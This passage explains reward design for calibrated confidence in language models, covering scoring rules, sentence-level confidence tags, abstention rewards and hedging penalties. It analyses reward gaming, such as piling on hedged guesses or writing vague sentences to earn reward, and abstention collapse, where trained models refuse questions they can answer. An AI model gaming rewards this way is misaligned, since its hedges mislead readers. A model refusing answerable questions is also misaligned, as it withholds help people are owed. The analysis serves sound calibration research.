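If a claim has probability p of being true and the model states confidence c, the expected reward is 2pc − c², or p² − (c − p)², which is highest at c = p. The reward itself is z − (c − z)², where z is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. This is the negative Brier score plus one point for a true claim. The extra point doesn't change the best confidence to state for a fixed claim, but it does matter when the model chooses what to claim. With an honest confidence the expected reward is p², so a claim that is more likely to be true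 earns more.

The derivation also relates the squared error to readers' losses. If the model states 0.9 instead of 0.7 for Brandt's university, readers with thresholds between those values see a claim they would have preferred not to see. A reader with threshold t loses 2(t − 0.7), which rises from 0 to 0.4 as t goes from 0.7 to 0.9. These readers make up a fifth of the total and lose 0.2 on average, so the average loss across all readers is 0.04. This equals the difference between the expected Brier losses of 0.25 at a stated confidence of 0.9 and 0.21 at 0.7.

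Thresholds don't have to count equally. Wu and colleagues also tried weights proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), which are largest near 0 and 1, and left out thresholds within ε of either end. The average is then

[z ln(c/ε) + (1 − z) ln((1 − c)/(1 − ε))] / ln((1 − ε)/ε),

with c clipped to the range from ε to 1 − ε. This is the clipped log score, rescaled, again with an extra point for a true claim. Clipping therefore has a meaning too: it ignores readers who want to be more than 1 − ε sure.

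With ε at 0.001, readers with thresholds above 0.9 have 34% of the total weight, compared with 10% under the even spread. Those with thresholds below 0.1 also have 34%, and the rest have 32%. The log score penalizes confident errors harshly because it puts extra weight on the strictest readers.

Even the rescaling affects the weights. Averaging the original t/(1 − t) penalty evenly over thresholds gives a score of c for a true claim and c + ln(1 − c) for a false one. That rule is also strictly proper, but its score for false claims has no lower limit because the original penalty for errors is so large for strict readers.

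Gneiting and Raftery present a 1989 theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish, which shows that, under mild conditions, every proper rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted average of this kind. The rule is strictly proper if every range of thresholds has some weight. Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing how much each reader's tolerance for error counts. A fixed threshold puts all the weight on one kind of reader. A medical service could put most of the weight on thresholds above 0.9, but if it put none on lower thresholds, the model would get no reward for distinguishing a claim with p = 0.2 from one with p = 0.7.

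Wu and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with each reward on mathematics problems and tested both on two years of the AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year. On the 2024 problems, the Brier version had the better AUROC (0.955 against 0.894) and the lower calibration error (0.032 against 0.075). The log version did better (1.320 against 1.153, on a logarithmic scale) on a measure of how much the ratio of correct to wrong answers improves when the model withholds answers with confidence below the reader's threshold. On the 2025 problems, the same version did better on each measure.

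The log version's advantage fits its heavier weight on strict thresholds, but a difference in training method could explain some of the results. Wu and colleagues trained the log version with GRPO because it was more stable that way, and the Brier version with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method.

The Brier version, trained only on mathematics, was also tested on SimpleQA's factual questions. AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704, so some ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones carried over. Calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, which is still very high. The model answered only 6% of the questions correctly and remained far too confident.

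### LoVeC: a confidence after every sentence

LoVeC, the method of Zhang and colleagues, applies the log score to the 0-to-10 confidence tags that the model puts after each sentence. With c for the tag and f for the judge's grade, both divided by 10, the confidence reward for an answer with n sentences is

λ · (1/n) · Σ [1 + (f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c)) / R],

where the sum runs over the sentences, R is a constant that sets the range and λ sets the overall scale. The grade f replaces the yes-or-no label z. It enters the formula linearly, which is why the best report is the expected grade. Dividing by n means that a longer answer doesn't earn more just for having more sentences.

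The code that Zhang and colleagues print adds a step that raises each sentence's score to the power 1.5, keeping the sign, to exaggerate good and bad results. This makes the score no longer exactly proper. For a claim with a yes-or-no label and p = 0.7, the best confidence becomes about 0.72, but the best tag on the 0-to-10 scale is still 7, so the practical effect is slight. The code also gives an accuracy bonus of up to 1.5 points, on a scale where the confidence score runs from about −32 to 32, and deducts 30 for a missing or malformed tag.

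Zhang and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns the format by imitating answers with correct tags. They then continued with either GRPO, using the reward above, or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses. Both responses in a DPO pair contain the same sentences, but the better one has the judge's grades as its tags and the worse one has random wrong tags.

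DPO uses no scoring rule, and a tag that misses by 1 counts as just as wrong as one that misses by 10. In theory, this has a drawback: if seven in ten sentences of a certain kind get a grade of 10 and the rest get 0, the pairs train the model to prefer a tag of 10 to a tag of 7, much as the straight-line reward does.

To compare methods on the same text, Zhang and colleagues had the untrained model write the answers and each method rate the sentences. The main baseline was LUQ, which samples several answers to the same question and measures how well they agree. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on held-out subjects from WildHallu (the only collection used for training) and on Bios (a set of 183 people with Wikipedia pages). The Brier scores and Spearman correlations below are multiplied by 100.

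| Method | WildHallu Brier | WildHallu Spearman | Bios Brier | Bios Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ | 14.5 | 56.8 | 20.0 | 63.8 |
| Untrained model | 10.8 | 9.1 | 20.9 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | 9.1 | 51.1 | 16.6 | 56.0 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 5.7 | 57.0 | 8.5 | 64.7 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 6.0 | 60.4 | 9.0 | 65.6 |

A Brier score of 5.7 corresponds to a typical error of about 2.4 points on the 0-to-10 scale, compared with 3.8 points for LUQ. DPO scored close to GRPO despite its drawback, and on a third dataset, PopQA, it did better, with a Brier score of 9.6 against GRPO's 11.3.

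Nearly all of GRPO's improvement over LUQ is in calibration. Their Spearman correlations are almost the same, so they rank sentences about equally well. LUQ measures agreement between samples, and 70% agreement doesn't necessarily mean a 70% chance of being true. Even the untrained model has a better Brier score than LUQ on WildHallu, although the untrained model's ranking is close to useless. Rescaling LUQ's scores to fit some labelled examples would probably close part of the calibration gap.

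LoVeC's clearer advantage is speed. It writes its tags along with the answer and runs about 20 times faster than LUQ. The two methods also capture different information. Averaging LUQ's scores with the DPO model's tags raised the Spearman correlation on Bios from 67.4 to 72.5 when the model wrote its own answers.

Zhang and colleagues also trained versions with rewards based on the squared and the absolute difference between tag and grade. On the same WildHallu texts, they found:

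| Reward | Brier | Calibration error | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 5.7 | 2.5 | 57.0 |
| Quadratic | 7.0 | 8.7 | 55.1 |
| Linear | 8.5 | 10.8 | 54.3 |

The order was the same when each model wrote its own answers. Zhang and colleagues say the log reward succeeded because it is a proper scoring rule that sharply penalizes overconfidence. But the quadratic reward is also proper, so propriety can't explain why the log reward did better. The sharper penalties might explain it, but each reward has only one set of results, and the Brier reward gave the better calibration in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

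The linear reward came last but didn't fail completely, probably in part because the labels were graded. Under a linear reward, the best report with yes-or-no labels is always 0 or 1, whereas with grades from 0 to 10 it is the median grade, which can fall anywhere on the scale and still gives some information about the sentence.

GRPO appears to have taught the model what the numbers in the tags mean. Zhang and colleagues gave the models a false sentence describing MiniGPT4, an AI system, as a lightweight variant of GPT-4, and listed the tags to which each model assigned the highest probability. For the GRPO model these were 2, 3, 4 and 5, in that order. The model with only fine-tuning ranked 0 first and 10 second, as if the two were close in value. Imitation treats every wrong tag as equally wrong, while the log reward gives partial credit for a tag close to the right one.

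Some false statements get low confidence tags, but others get high ones. In one medical answer, the DPO model gave a 2 to the false statement that doctors commonly treat stiff person syndrome with antibiotics. In an answer about Daubert, a US Supreme Court case on expert evidence, it gave an 8 to the false statement that the ruling had a panel of scientific advisors evaluate such evidence. The ruling gave that role to trial judges, as another sentence in the same answer correctly says.

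A tag also depends on the ones before it, so the tags in one answer aren't independent judgments. When Zhang and colleagues hid the earlier tags, the GRPO model's Brier score worsened from 5.7 to 8.1 and its Spearman correlation fell from 57.0 to 43.0. They suggest that the model uses earlier tags as a reference point for judging the current sentence.

Unlike Bani-Harouni and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues train the text and the confidence together, so the model can also raise its reward by changing what it writes. With honest confidence, the expected log score is highest when the outcome is nearly certain. A sentence that is sure to be right loses nothing, while one with a 0.7 chance of being right loses 0.61 on average before rescaling. The reward therefore favors safe, vague sentences over informative ones.

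LoVeC's reward also gives the model little reason to avoid falsehoods. It penalizes a confidence tag that doesn't match the sentence's accuracy, but not the false sentence itself. In the printed code, a completely false sentence tagged 0 earns 31.6 points and a completely true one tagged 10 earns 33.1, with the difference coming from a small accuracy bonus.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether training had changed the text in such ways. On WildHallu, the average answer fell from 134 words in the untrained model to 131 after GRPO, and average factuality rose from 0.72 to 0.73. Variety of content and vocabulary barely changed, and a review of 100 answers from each trained model found no systematic repetition or copying of prompts. These checks don't count correct details, so they could miss a modest shift toward vaguer sentences, but a large shift should have raised factuality more than this.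 The trained model's answers contain about as much false content as before, but its tags give readers a much better idea of which sentences to doubt.

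## Credit for hedged and withheld claims

LoVeC puts a confidence score after every sentence, which few readers would want in a biography. In ordinary prose, writers show their confidence more coarsely, by asserting a claim, hedging it with a word such as "probably", or leaving it out. A reward function can assign a fixed value to each of these three actions.

### A payoff table with three actions

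Suppose a reward adds up these payoffs over all the claims in an answer:

| Action | Claim is true | Claim is false | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assert | +1 | −3 | 4p − 3 |
| Hedge | +0.5 | −0.5 | p − 0.5 |
| Omit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is the error penalty of Kalai and colleagues with t = 0.75. Hedging beats omission when p − 0.5 is positive, or p > 0.5. Asserting beats hedging when 4p − 3 exceeds p − 0.5, or p > 5/6 (about 0.83). The model therefore scores best by omitting claims with p below 0.5, hedging those between 0.5 and 0.83, and asserting the rest.

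For Hedda Brandt's biography, the expected payoffs are:

| Candidate claim | p | Assert | Hedge | Omit | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | 0.98 | +0.92 | +0.48 | 0 | Assert |
| Country of birth | 0.9 | +0.60 | +0.40 | 0 | Assert |
| University | 0.7 | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0 | Hedge |
| Year of first book | 0.5 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 | Hedge or omit |
| Exact date of birth | 0.2 | −2.20 | −0.30 | 0 | Omit |

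The model now includes the claim about the university, which the plain penalty removed, but hedges it. The option to hedge also affects fairly safe claims. If the model could only assert or omit a claim with p = 0.8, it would assert it and earn 0.2, but hedging earns 0.3.

Changing a single entry in the table can ruin this arrangement. Suppose the designer sets no penalty for a false hedge, since the model did warn the reader. Hedging then earns 0.5p, which is more than omission earns for any claim that has a chance of being true. The model can now add Brandt's date of birth to the biography with "possibly" in front of it, followed by a second and third possible date. A hundred hedged guesses with a 1% chance each earn an expected total of 0.5 points, as much as one hedged claim that is certainly true. Under the original table, they would lose 49 points.

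Too large a penalty for a false hedge has the opposite effect and leaves the model no reason to hedge. If a true hedge gains g points and a false one loses h, hedging beats omission when p is above h/(g + h). Asserting beats omission when p is above 0.75, so hedging is useful only if h/(g + h) is below 0.75. With g at 0.5, h must be below 1.5. A designer who thinks of a hedge as half an assertion would halve both rewards in the first row, giving +0.5 and −1.5, which is exactly at this limit. The expected reward for hedging would then always be half that for asserting, so asserting would be better whenever both were positive, and omission would be better whenever both were negative.

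Checker errors also move the boundaries. The example checker accepted 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones, so it never accepts any kind of claim more than 80% of the time, which is below the 83% needed for an assertion. The model therefore does best to assert nothing, hedge Brandt's profession, country of birth and university, and omit the other two claims.

Omitting an uncertain step from a mathematical solution can make the rest incoherent, so Wu and colleagues had their model write every step with a stated confidence, and proposed highlighting steps whose confidence falls below the reader's threshold. They had labels only for final answers, so in one version they used the lowest step confidence as the confidence in the whole solution. On 100 very hard problems, the AUROC for individual steps rose from 0.617 to 0.788.

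### Why the table is a coarse scoring rule

Each action is a rough report of p. Omitting a claim reports a probability below 0.5, hedging reports one between 0.5 and 0.83, and asserting reports a higher one. If the model instead stated a number c and received the reward for the action whose range contains c, no report would have a higher expected reward than the true p. The reward is therefore a proper scoring rule. It isn't strictly proper, because 0.55 and 0.8 both count as hedging, so they receive the same reward and the reader sees "probably" either way.

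The table also fits the earlier account of scoring rules as averages over readers. Moving from omission to hedging adds 0.5 if the claim is true and subtracts 0.5 if it is false, which suits a reader with a threshold of 0.5. Moving from hedging to asserting adds another 0.5 if the claim is true and subtracts another 2.5 if it is false, a 5 to 1 ratio that suits a reader with a threshold of 5/6. The table therefore accounts for only these two kinds of reader.

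More grades of hedging, such as "possibly" and "almost certainly", would serve more kinds of reader. With a grade for every threshold from 0 to 1, all weighted equally, the table amounts to the Brier-type reward that Wu and colleagues derived, as He, He and colleagues (2026) also prove in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. (A reward for hedging words must also settle how much doubt each word conveys, which is the concern of rewards based on what a reader can infer.)

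### What training does with abstention credit

Most of the evidence on how models respond to such payoffs comes from short questions, where withholding a claim means replying "I don't know". The usual reward is +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and some value r for an abstention. An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so answering beats abstaining when p is above (1 + r)/2. In theory, raising r from −1 to −0.9 should remove only answers with less than a 5% chance of being right, and raising it to 0 should remove those below 50%.

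In October 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues reported in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that adjusting r, the reward for abstaining, gives little control over how often a model answers. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five values of r on three sets of factual questions. At r = −1, where an abstention scores the same as an error, the models answered nearly every question. At r = −0.9, coverage, the share of questions answered, dropped sharply. Further increases to −0.75, −0.5 and 0 changed it little, and not always downward.

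Their main experiment extended the range to 0.5. For the same model, coverage was:

| r | p needed to answer, in theory | Natural Questions | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 52% | 19% | 74% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 51% | 20% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 47% | 23% | 73% |

On PopQA, the model answered more questions when the reward for abstaining was higher. Across three models and three question sets, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations.

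GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably explains much of the abrupt drop. Suppose that four of five rollouts answer wrongly and one abstains. With r at −0.9, the average reward is −0.98 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so the abstention has an advantage of 0.08/0.04, or 2. With r at 0, the average is −0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the advantage is again 2. In a group like this, any gap between the rewards for an abstention and an error, however small, produces the same update. The update disappears only at r = −1, where there is no gap.

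In January 2026, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues reported a more gradual trade-off in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They used GRPO to train two small models on four-option medical exam questions, adding "I don't know" as a fifth option. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| r | Qwen-3-4B: correct / wrong / abstained | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / wrong / abstained |
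|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 61 / 39 / 0 | 49 / 51 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 60 / 33 / 7 | 46 / 46 / 7 |
| 0 | 56 / 27 / 16 | 15 / 6 / 78 |
| 0.3 | 48 / 10 / 41 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

The top row matches the theory. A random pick from four options is right a quarter of the time and earns −0.5 on average, so at r = −0.5 abstaining is never better than guessing. As r increases, Qwen abstains gradually more often and gives up many more wrong answers than right ones. Granite's abstention rate jumps from 7% to 78% in one step, and then it stops answering altogether. Jha and colleagues conclude that r gives direct control over the trade-off, but only the Qwen results support this. Their test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

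A second experiment, on open-ended mathematics problems, shows that abstention can rise smoothly with r and still be too frequent. Granite almost never said "I don't know" on these problems, so reinforcement learning alone had almost no abstentions to reinforce, and the trained model never abstained. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned Granite to abstain on questions it had got wrong, and applied reinforcement learning after that. Abstentions now climbed from 5% to 98% as r went from −0.95 to 0.25, with no sudden jump. But at r = 0, where the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong, it abstained on 96% of the problems, even though the original model had solved half of them.

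Why would a model stop answering questions it can answer? Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer a mathematical explanation. Let a be the probability that the model answers a question, v the log-odds of answering (the logarithm of a/(1 − a)), and v₀ the log-odds before training. Training usually includes a penalty, with some strength β, for drifting away from the original model. The combined push on v is

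a(1 − a) · [m − β(v − v₀)],

where m is the expected gain from answering instead of abstaining. The first term in the brackets comes from the reward and the second from the drift penalty. Both are multiplied by a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Once the model has almost stopped answering, the reward no longer encourages good answers, and the drift penalty no longer pulls the model back.

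This alone would make the model abstain only on questions where answering loses points. But the model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on many hard questions can make it less likely to answer the easy ones. Che and colleagues expect a collapse only if answering everything would score worse on average than abstaining from everything. The medical exam results fit that condition. Before training, Granite got 46.8% right, so answering everything would score −0.06 on average, less than abstaining earns at r = 0. Qwen got 67.5% right, for an average of 0.35, above every abstention reward in the sweep.

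Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. On 500 questions that the model reliably got right, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right at least 94% of the time. The collapse disappeared when the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and took more than 6,000 steps to recover. The researchers chose the mixture so that answering everything would lose points, and they restricted the first word of each reply to either answering or refusing. The experiment therefore shows that the collapse can happen, but not how common it is in ordinary training.

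Both groups recommend taking the decision to abstain out of training. Che and colleagues train the model to answer every question and report its confidence, and withhold low-confidence answers only when people use the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues train for accuracy alone and use a separate classifier on the model's internal activations to select which answers to withhold. They compared this with TruthRL, a method that gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, and with versions of TruthRL that give −0.5 or 0.5 for an abstention. At the same coverage, the classifier approach had an error rate 1.5 points lower on average, though it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons.

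Abstention training also did little to improve the choice of questions to skip. The original model would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had the original model decline the same number of questions, choosing those on which ten sampled answers disagreed most in meaning, and it would have wrongly answered 84.6% of these. TruthRL's lower error rate came from giving better answers.

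With long answers, a reward that sums over many claims takes many different values, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation should mostly preserve the relative sizes of the payoffs. The condition for collapse can still hold, though. Asserting all five claims about Brandt earns −1.88 on average, so an empty answer would score higher. Some long-form rewards favor refusal even more. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) includes a reward that gives 1 point if no sentence is unsupported or contradicted and 0 otherwise. A refusal makes no factual claims, so it can earn the maximum.

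### Stating the threshold in the prompt

A fixed payoff table suits one kind of reader, so it would be useful to let each reader set a confidence threshold t for the model to follow. Wu and colleagues tried this, but the model's refusals hardly changed with t, and it still gave wrong answers at t = 1, where only certainty justifies an answer. Wu and colleagues blamed noisy training. He and colleagues instead blame the way GRPO processed the rewards, and they designed RLEC (Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets) to fix it.

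As in the abstention sweep, dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the penalty's size in any group with only two outcomes. If four of eight rollouts are wrong and four abstain, each abstention gets an advantage of +1 and each error gets −1, whether the penalty is 1 point (t = 0.5) or 9 points (t = 0.9). Only groups that contain correct answers, errors and abstentions can reflect the penalty's size. He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Doubling the group size to 16 didn't make the model respond to t.

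RLEC subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the same group, the advantages are then ±0.5 at t = 0.5 and ±4.5 at t = 0.9. This restores the signal but creates another problem, since the penalty reaches 99 points at t = 0.99 and a few strict prompts can dominate training. He and colleagues therefore multiply every payoff by (1 − t)^b:

- a correct answer earns (1 − t)^b
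- a wrong answer earns −t(1 − t)^(b−1)
- an abstention earns 0.

The expected reward for answering is (1 − t)^(b−1) · (p − t), which is positive exactly when p is above t, whatever the value of b. Setting b = 0 gives the original penalty. With b = 1, the penalty for a wrong answer never exceeds 1 point. RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1, so that differences between thresholds are large early in training and updates are more stable later.

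He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 mathematics and reading questions, with stated thresholds t between 0 and 0.9. Raising t from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the average abstention rate across eight benchmarks from about 19% to 49%, and average accuracy on the answered questions from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with TruthRL or with Wu and colleagues' original method barely responded to t. When He and colleagues restored the division by the standard deviation in RLEC, the model also stopped responding to t, which is good evidence for their explanation. Keeping b at 0 made abstention rates fluctuate sharply, and keeping it at 1 left the model insensitive to t.

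RLEC is weakest on obscure facts, which matter most for long factual answers. Even the larger, 30-billion-parameter version could answer only 8% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA-Verified, a revised set of short factual questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell short of the stated threshold, t, by an average of 37 points, about the same as after ordinary right-or-wrong training. It abstained more usefully than the ordinary model, though. On a score that gives 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one, it averaged −0.13, compared with −0.31 for the ordinary model and 0 for refusing every question.

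A reported confidence can serve the same purpose, because a program can hide any answer whose confidence is below t. He and colleagues compared RLEC with a model trained to report its confidence using the Brier-type reward. On a score pooled over all the benchmark questions, the confidence model did better at 4 billion parameters (0.235 against 0.214) and RLEC did better at 30 billion (0.261 against 0.236). The confidence model reported only multiples of 0.1, whereas RLEC responded to changes in t as small as 0.01. Each setting had only one training run, so neither approach has a clear lead.

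### Hedging as an exploit

A reward for long answers can also give hedges too much credit, and image captioning provides a direct test of this. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to write detailed captions. A judge model compares each caption with a reference caption, checks the differences against the image and lists the errors in each. Leaving out a salient detail is penalized as an error.

That penalty sets the probability of being correct above which a detail should be included. By default, a major error such as a false detail has a weight of 1.6, and a medium error such as an omission has a weight of 1.25. Mentioning a detail that has probability p of being correct carries an expected penalty of 1.6(1 − p), which is below 1.25 when p is above 0.22. With equal weights, the expected penalty for mentioning a detail is never higher than for omitting it. As expected, training with equal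 weights gave more false details per caption than training with the default weights (2.18 versus 1.60) and fewer missing ones (0.49 versus 0.76).

When both errors and omissions lose points, a vague phrase becomes attractive. A caption that calls an awning "red or orange" mentions the color without committing to one. *ClaimDiff-RL* guards against this in two ways. The judge treats a hedge as an error if the image clearly settles the matter. A separate program then counts hedging phrases, such as "possibly", "appears" and "hard to tell", and multiplies the reward by

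exp(−0.1 · max(0, n − n_free)),

where n is the number of hedging phrases and n_free is a free quota of one for every 90 words. A 180-word caption with five hedges has three too many, so it loses 26% of its reward.

The trained model used 1.75 hedging phrases per 100 words without this penalty and 0.89 with it. Captions with the penalty had slightly fewer false details (1.52 against 1.60) and slightly more missing ones (0.80 against 0.76), so most of the extra hedging had little effect on accuracy or detail. Because both models were already trained, the comparison doesn't show how much the model hedged before reinforcement learning. Some of the difference could be ordinary caution that the penalty removed.

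The main objection to penalizing hedges is that the phrase counter penalizes honest doubt as well as evasion. Suppose we add a penalty of 0.1 to every hedge in the three-action table, whether or not the claim is true. The range of probabilities in which hedging is best shrinks from 0.5–0.83 to 0.6–0.8. With an added penalty of 0.25, the range vanishes, and the model omits every claim below 0.75 and asserts every claim above it. The biography then leaves out Brandt's university but states a claim with p = 0.8 without a hedge.

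The free quota is a partial reply, since it leaves room for occasional doubt. The model trained with the penalty stayed within the quota on average, using 0.89 hedging phrases per 100 words when 1.11 were allowed. The judge also has instructions to accept a hedge when the image is ambiguous. But the quota depends only on the length of the text, even though some subjects warrant more doubt than others. A biography of Hedda Brandt may need many more hedges than an equally long one of a famous scientist, yet both would have the same allowance. A model could also earn more free hedges by adding safe sentences.

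The judge's rule is harder to apply to factual writing. A captioning model can look at the image, so it can usually avoid hedging about something plainly visible. A model writing from memory can't see the evidence that the checker finds. A list of graduates may clearly show which university Brandt attended, but the model still has only a 0.7 chance of being right. If the reward treated "probably Uppsala" as an error because the evidence is clear, it would penalize the model for accurately expressing its uncertainty. The payoff table avoids this by subtracting points for a hedge only when the claim is false. Evasive hedges on unlikely claims then lose points on average, while a hedge on a claim with p = 0.7 still gains them.

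## Rewarding what a reader can infer from the text

A word such as "probably" has no fixed numerical value, so a reward for hedged prose needs a way to assign it one, such as a table of phrases and probabilities. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches a model's confidence to hedging phrases using a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". But a table doesn't cover a sentence like "some accounts place her at Lund, though Uppsala fits better", and its averages don't show how much readers disagree.

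In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) score the reader's conclusions instead of the text's wording. After reading the text, someone assigns a probability to each possible answer to a related question. The model is linguistically calibrated if these forecasts are calibrated.

### The training loop

Each round starts with a trivia question that has a known answer. Anthropic's Claude 2 turns the question into an open request, such as "Write a paragraph about the university that Hedda Brandt attended." The model in training writes the paragraph. A surrogate for a human reader then receives the paragraph and the original question.

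The surrogate consists of two small language models. The first lists every answer the paragraph suggests, and the second gives each answer a probability. Band and colleagues trained both to imitate Claude's forecasts, because calling Claude for every paragraph would have made training too inefficient. They had prompted Claude to ignore its prior knowledge of the answers.

The reward is the log probability the surrogate assigns to the true answer. PPO then updates the model, with the usual penalty for drift.

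Before reinforcement learning, Band and colleagues had the base model write eight paragraphs per request. They used Claude to merge the eight into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared, and then fine-tuned the model on the merged paragraphs.

Suppose the model gives Uppsala a 0.7 chance of being Brandt's university and Lund a 0.3 chance. Four possible texts would score as follows:

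| Text | Reader's forecast | Score if Uppsala | Score if Lund | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She studied at Uppsala." | Uppsala 99%, Lund 1% | −0.01 | −4.6 | −1.39 |
| "I'm 70% sure it was Uppsala; otherwise it was Lund." | Uppsala 70%, Lund 30% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| "It was either Uppsala or Lund." | 50% each | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| "She may have had a university education." | No answer | −9.2 | −9.2 | −9.2 |

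The flat assertion is penalized heavily if the answer is Lund, because it leaves Lund only a 1% probability. The last text, an empty hedge, gives the true answer no probability, which training clips to 0.0001, so it scores far worse than a confident mistake. A payoff table that scores omissions as 0 would let the model skip the university. Here the question makes the university relevant, so the model has to say something useful about it.

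Information theory gives a more general reason why empty hedging should fail. For a reader who interprets every text correctly, the average log score equals the mutual information between text and answer, minus a constant. Mutual information here measures how much the text reveals about the answer, and rewriting the text without new knowledge can't increase it. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, tested scores that use this idea to compare a text with a reference text. They tried to inflate the scores with uninformative changes, such as adding filler sentences or turning every claim into a noncommittal hedge. Language models acting as judges agreed best with human ratings but were vulnerable to manipulation, while the information-based scores resisted it better. These tests used finished texts, and training a model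 to maximize the scores would be a much more thorough search for weaknesses.

### When the model can't list the alternatives

The reward can still favour overconfidence when the model has only one plausible answer. Suppose the question asks for Brandt's exact date of birth, and the model has a single candidate with a 0.2 chance of being right. The average reward is about −7.7 if the model gives that date a 20% chance, but −7.4 if it states the date as certain. This is because the model doesn't assign the other 80% to any particular date, so that probability adds nothing to the reward when the candidate is wrong.

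Another term in the reward widens this gap. The surrogate assigns each answer a probability separately, so the probabilities may not add up to 1, and the reward subtracts 5 times the difference between their sum and 1. If the honest text leaves 80% of the probability unassigned, it loses another 4 points. Band and colleagues prove that the full reward is strictly proper, but the proof assumes that the forecast can spread probability over every possible answer, and a paragraph can name only a few.

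In practice, the reward encourages the model to divide 100% among the answers it names. In two sample paragraphs, the trained model split its confidence 70/20/10. Asked for elements with properties of both metals and nonmetals, it gave 70% to metalloids, 20% to semimetals and 10% to semiconductors. The expected answer was metalloids, so this split would earn −0.36. On a question about proteins that control cell growth, the right answer got the 10%, which would earn −2.3.

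### What the 2024 experiments found

Band and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 7B on questions from TriviaQA. Their main baseline, Factuality RL, used the same questions but rewarded paragraphs only for containing the right answer. For the main tests, Claude read each paragraph and made a forecast. Accuracy and calibration error are measured for the top answer in that forecast.

| Model | TriviaQA: accuracy / error | Jeopardy: accuracy / error | SciQ: accuracy / error | BioASQ: accuracy / error |
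|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality RL | 63.3% / 0.367 | 64.1% / 0.359 | 56.1% / 0.439 | 38.0% / 0.620 |
| Supervised stage only | 61.0% / 0.166 | 62.5% / 0.162 | 54.9% / 0.313 | 38.5% / 0.389 |
| With the reader-based reward | 64.7% / 0.108 | 65.7% / 0.088 | 56.9% / 0.213 | 38.9% / 0.342 |

SciQ contains science exam questions, and BioASQ contains biomedical questions written by experts. The model was not trained on either set. Some of its calibration still carried over, although an error of 0.342 is large.

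The comparison with Factuality RL is less impressive than it looks. That model's paragraphs express no doubt, so the evaluation sets their confidence at 100%, which makes the calibration error equal to the error rate. Adding "I'm 63% sure" to every paragraph would have brought the calibration error close to zero on TriviaQA. The trained model's paragraphs are better evidence, because their confidence ranged widely and stayed close to the actual accuracy at each level.

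Most of the improvement in calibration came from the supervised stage. The reader-based reward then cut calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.166 to 0.108 and raised accuracy by almost 4 points. For comparison, when asked to state its uncertainty, GPT-4 answered 78% of a smaller TriviaQA sample correctly but had a calibration error of 0.212.

Human readers gave similar results. On 1,008 TriviaQA questions, their forecasts had a calibration error of 0.404 when they read paragraphs from Factuality RL, 0.163 when they read those from the supervised model and 0.116 when they read those from the fully trained model. Accuracy was about 60% for both reinforcement-learning models.

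Band and colleagues also had the models write biographies of 500 people, a task absent from training, and checked each claim against Wikipedia. Claim accuracy was 39.9% for Factuality RL, with a calibration error of 0.601, compared with 44.5% and 0.301 after the supervised stage and 46.8% and 0.266 with the reader-based reward. This test did use fixed numbers for verbal hedges, which Claude scored from a short table of phrases, with "possible" at 0.3 and "likely" at 0.75.

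Some of the confidence-trained models' accuracy may come from less precise claims, which Band and colleagues say were more common in those models' biographies. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) deliberately trains a model to be less specific when it is less confident. Such a model might date Brandt's first book to "the early 1870s" instead of "probably 1871".

### Claims that no question touches

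Band and colleagues score each training paragraph on only one question. In a sample paragraph about Tay-Sachs disease, the trained model gave a 70% chance to the correct gene, HEXA, and 30% to another gene, GAA. It then named the wrong enzyme for GAA. The question asked only which gene was mutated, so that error would not lower the reward. Training on many questions may teach the model to mark doubt more generally, and the biography results suggest that it does to some extent, but the reward does not directly penalize a false claim that the question doesn't cover.

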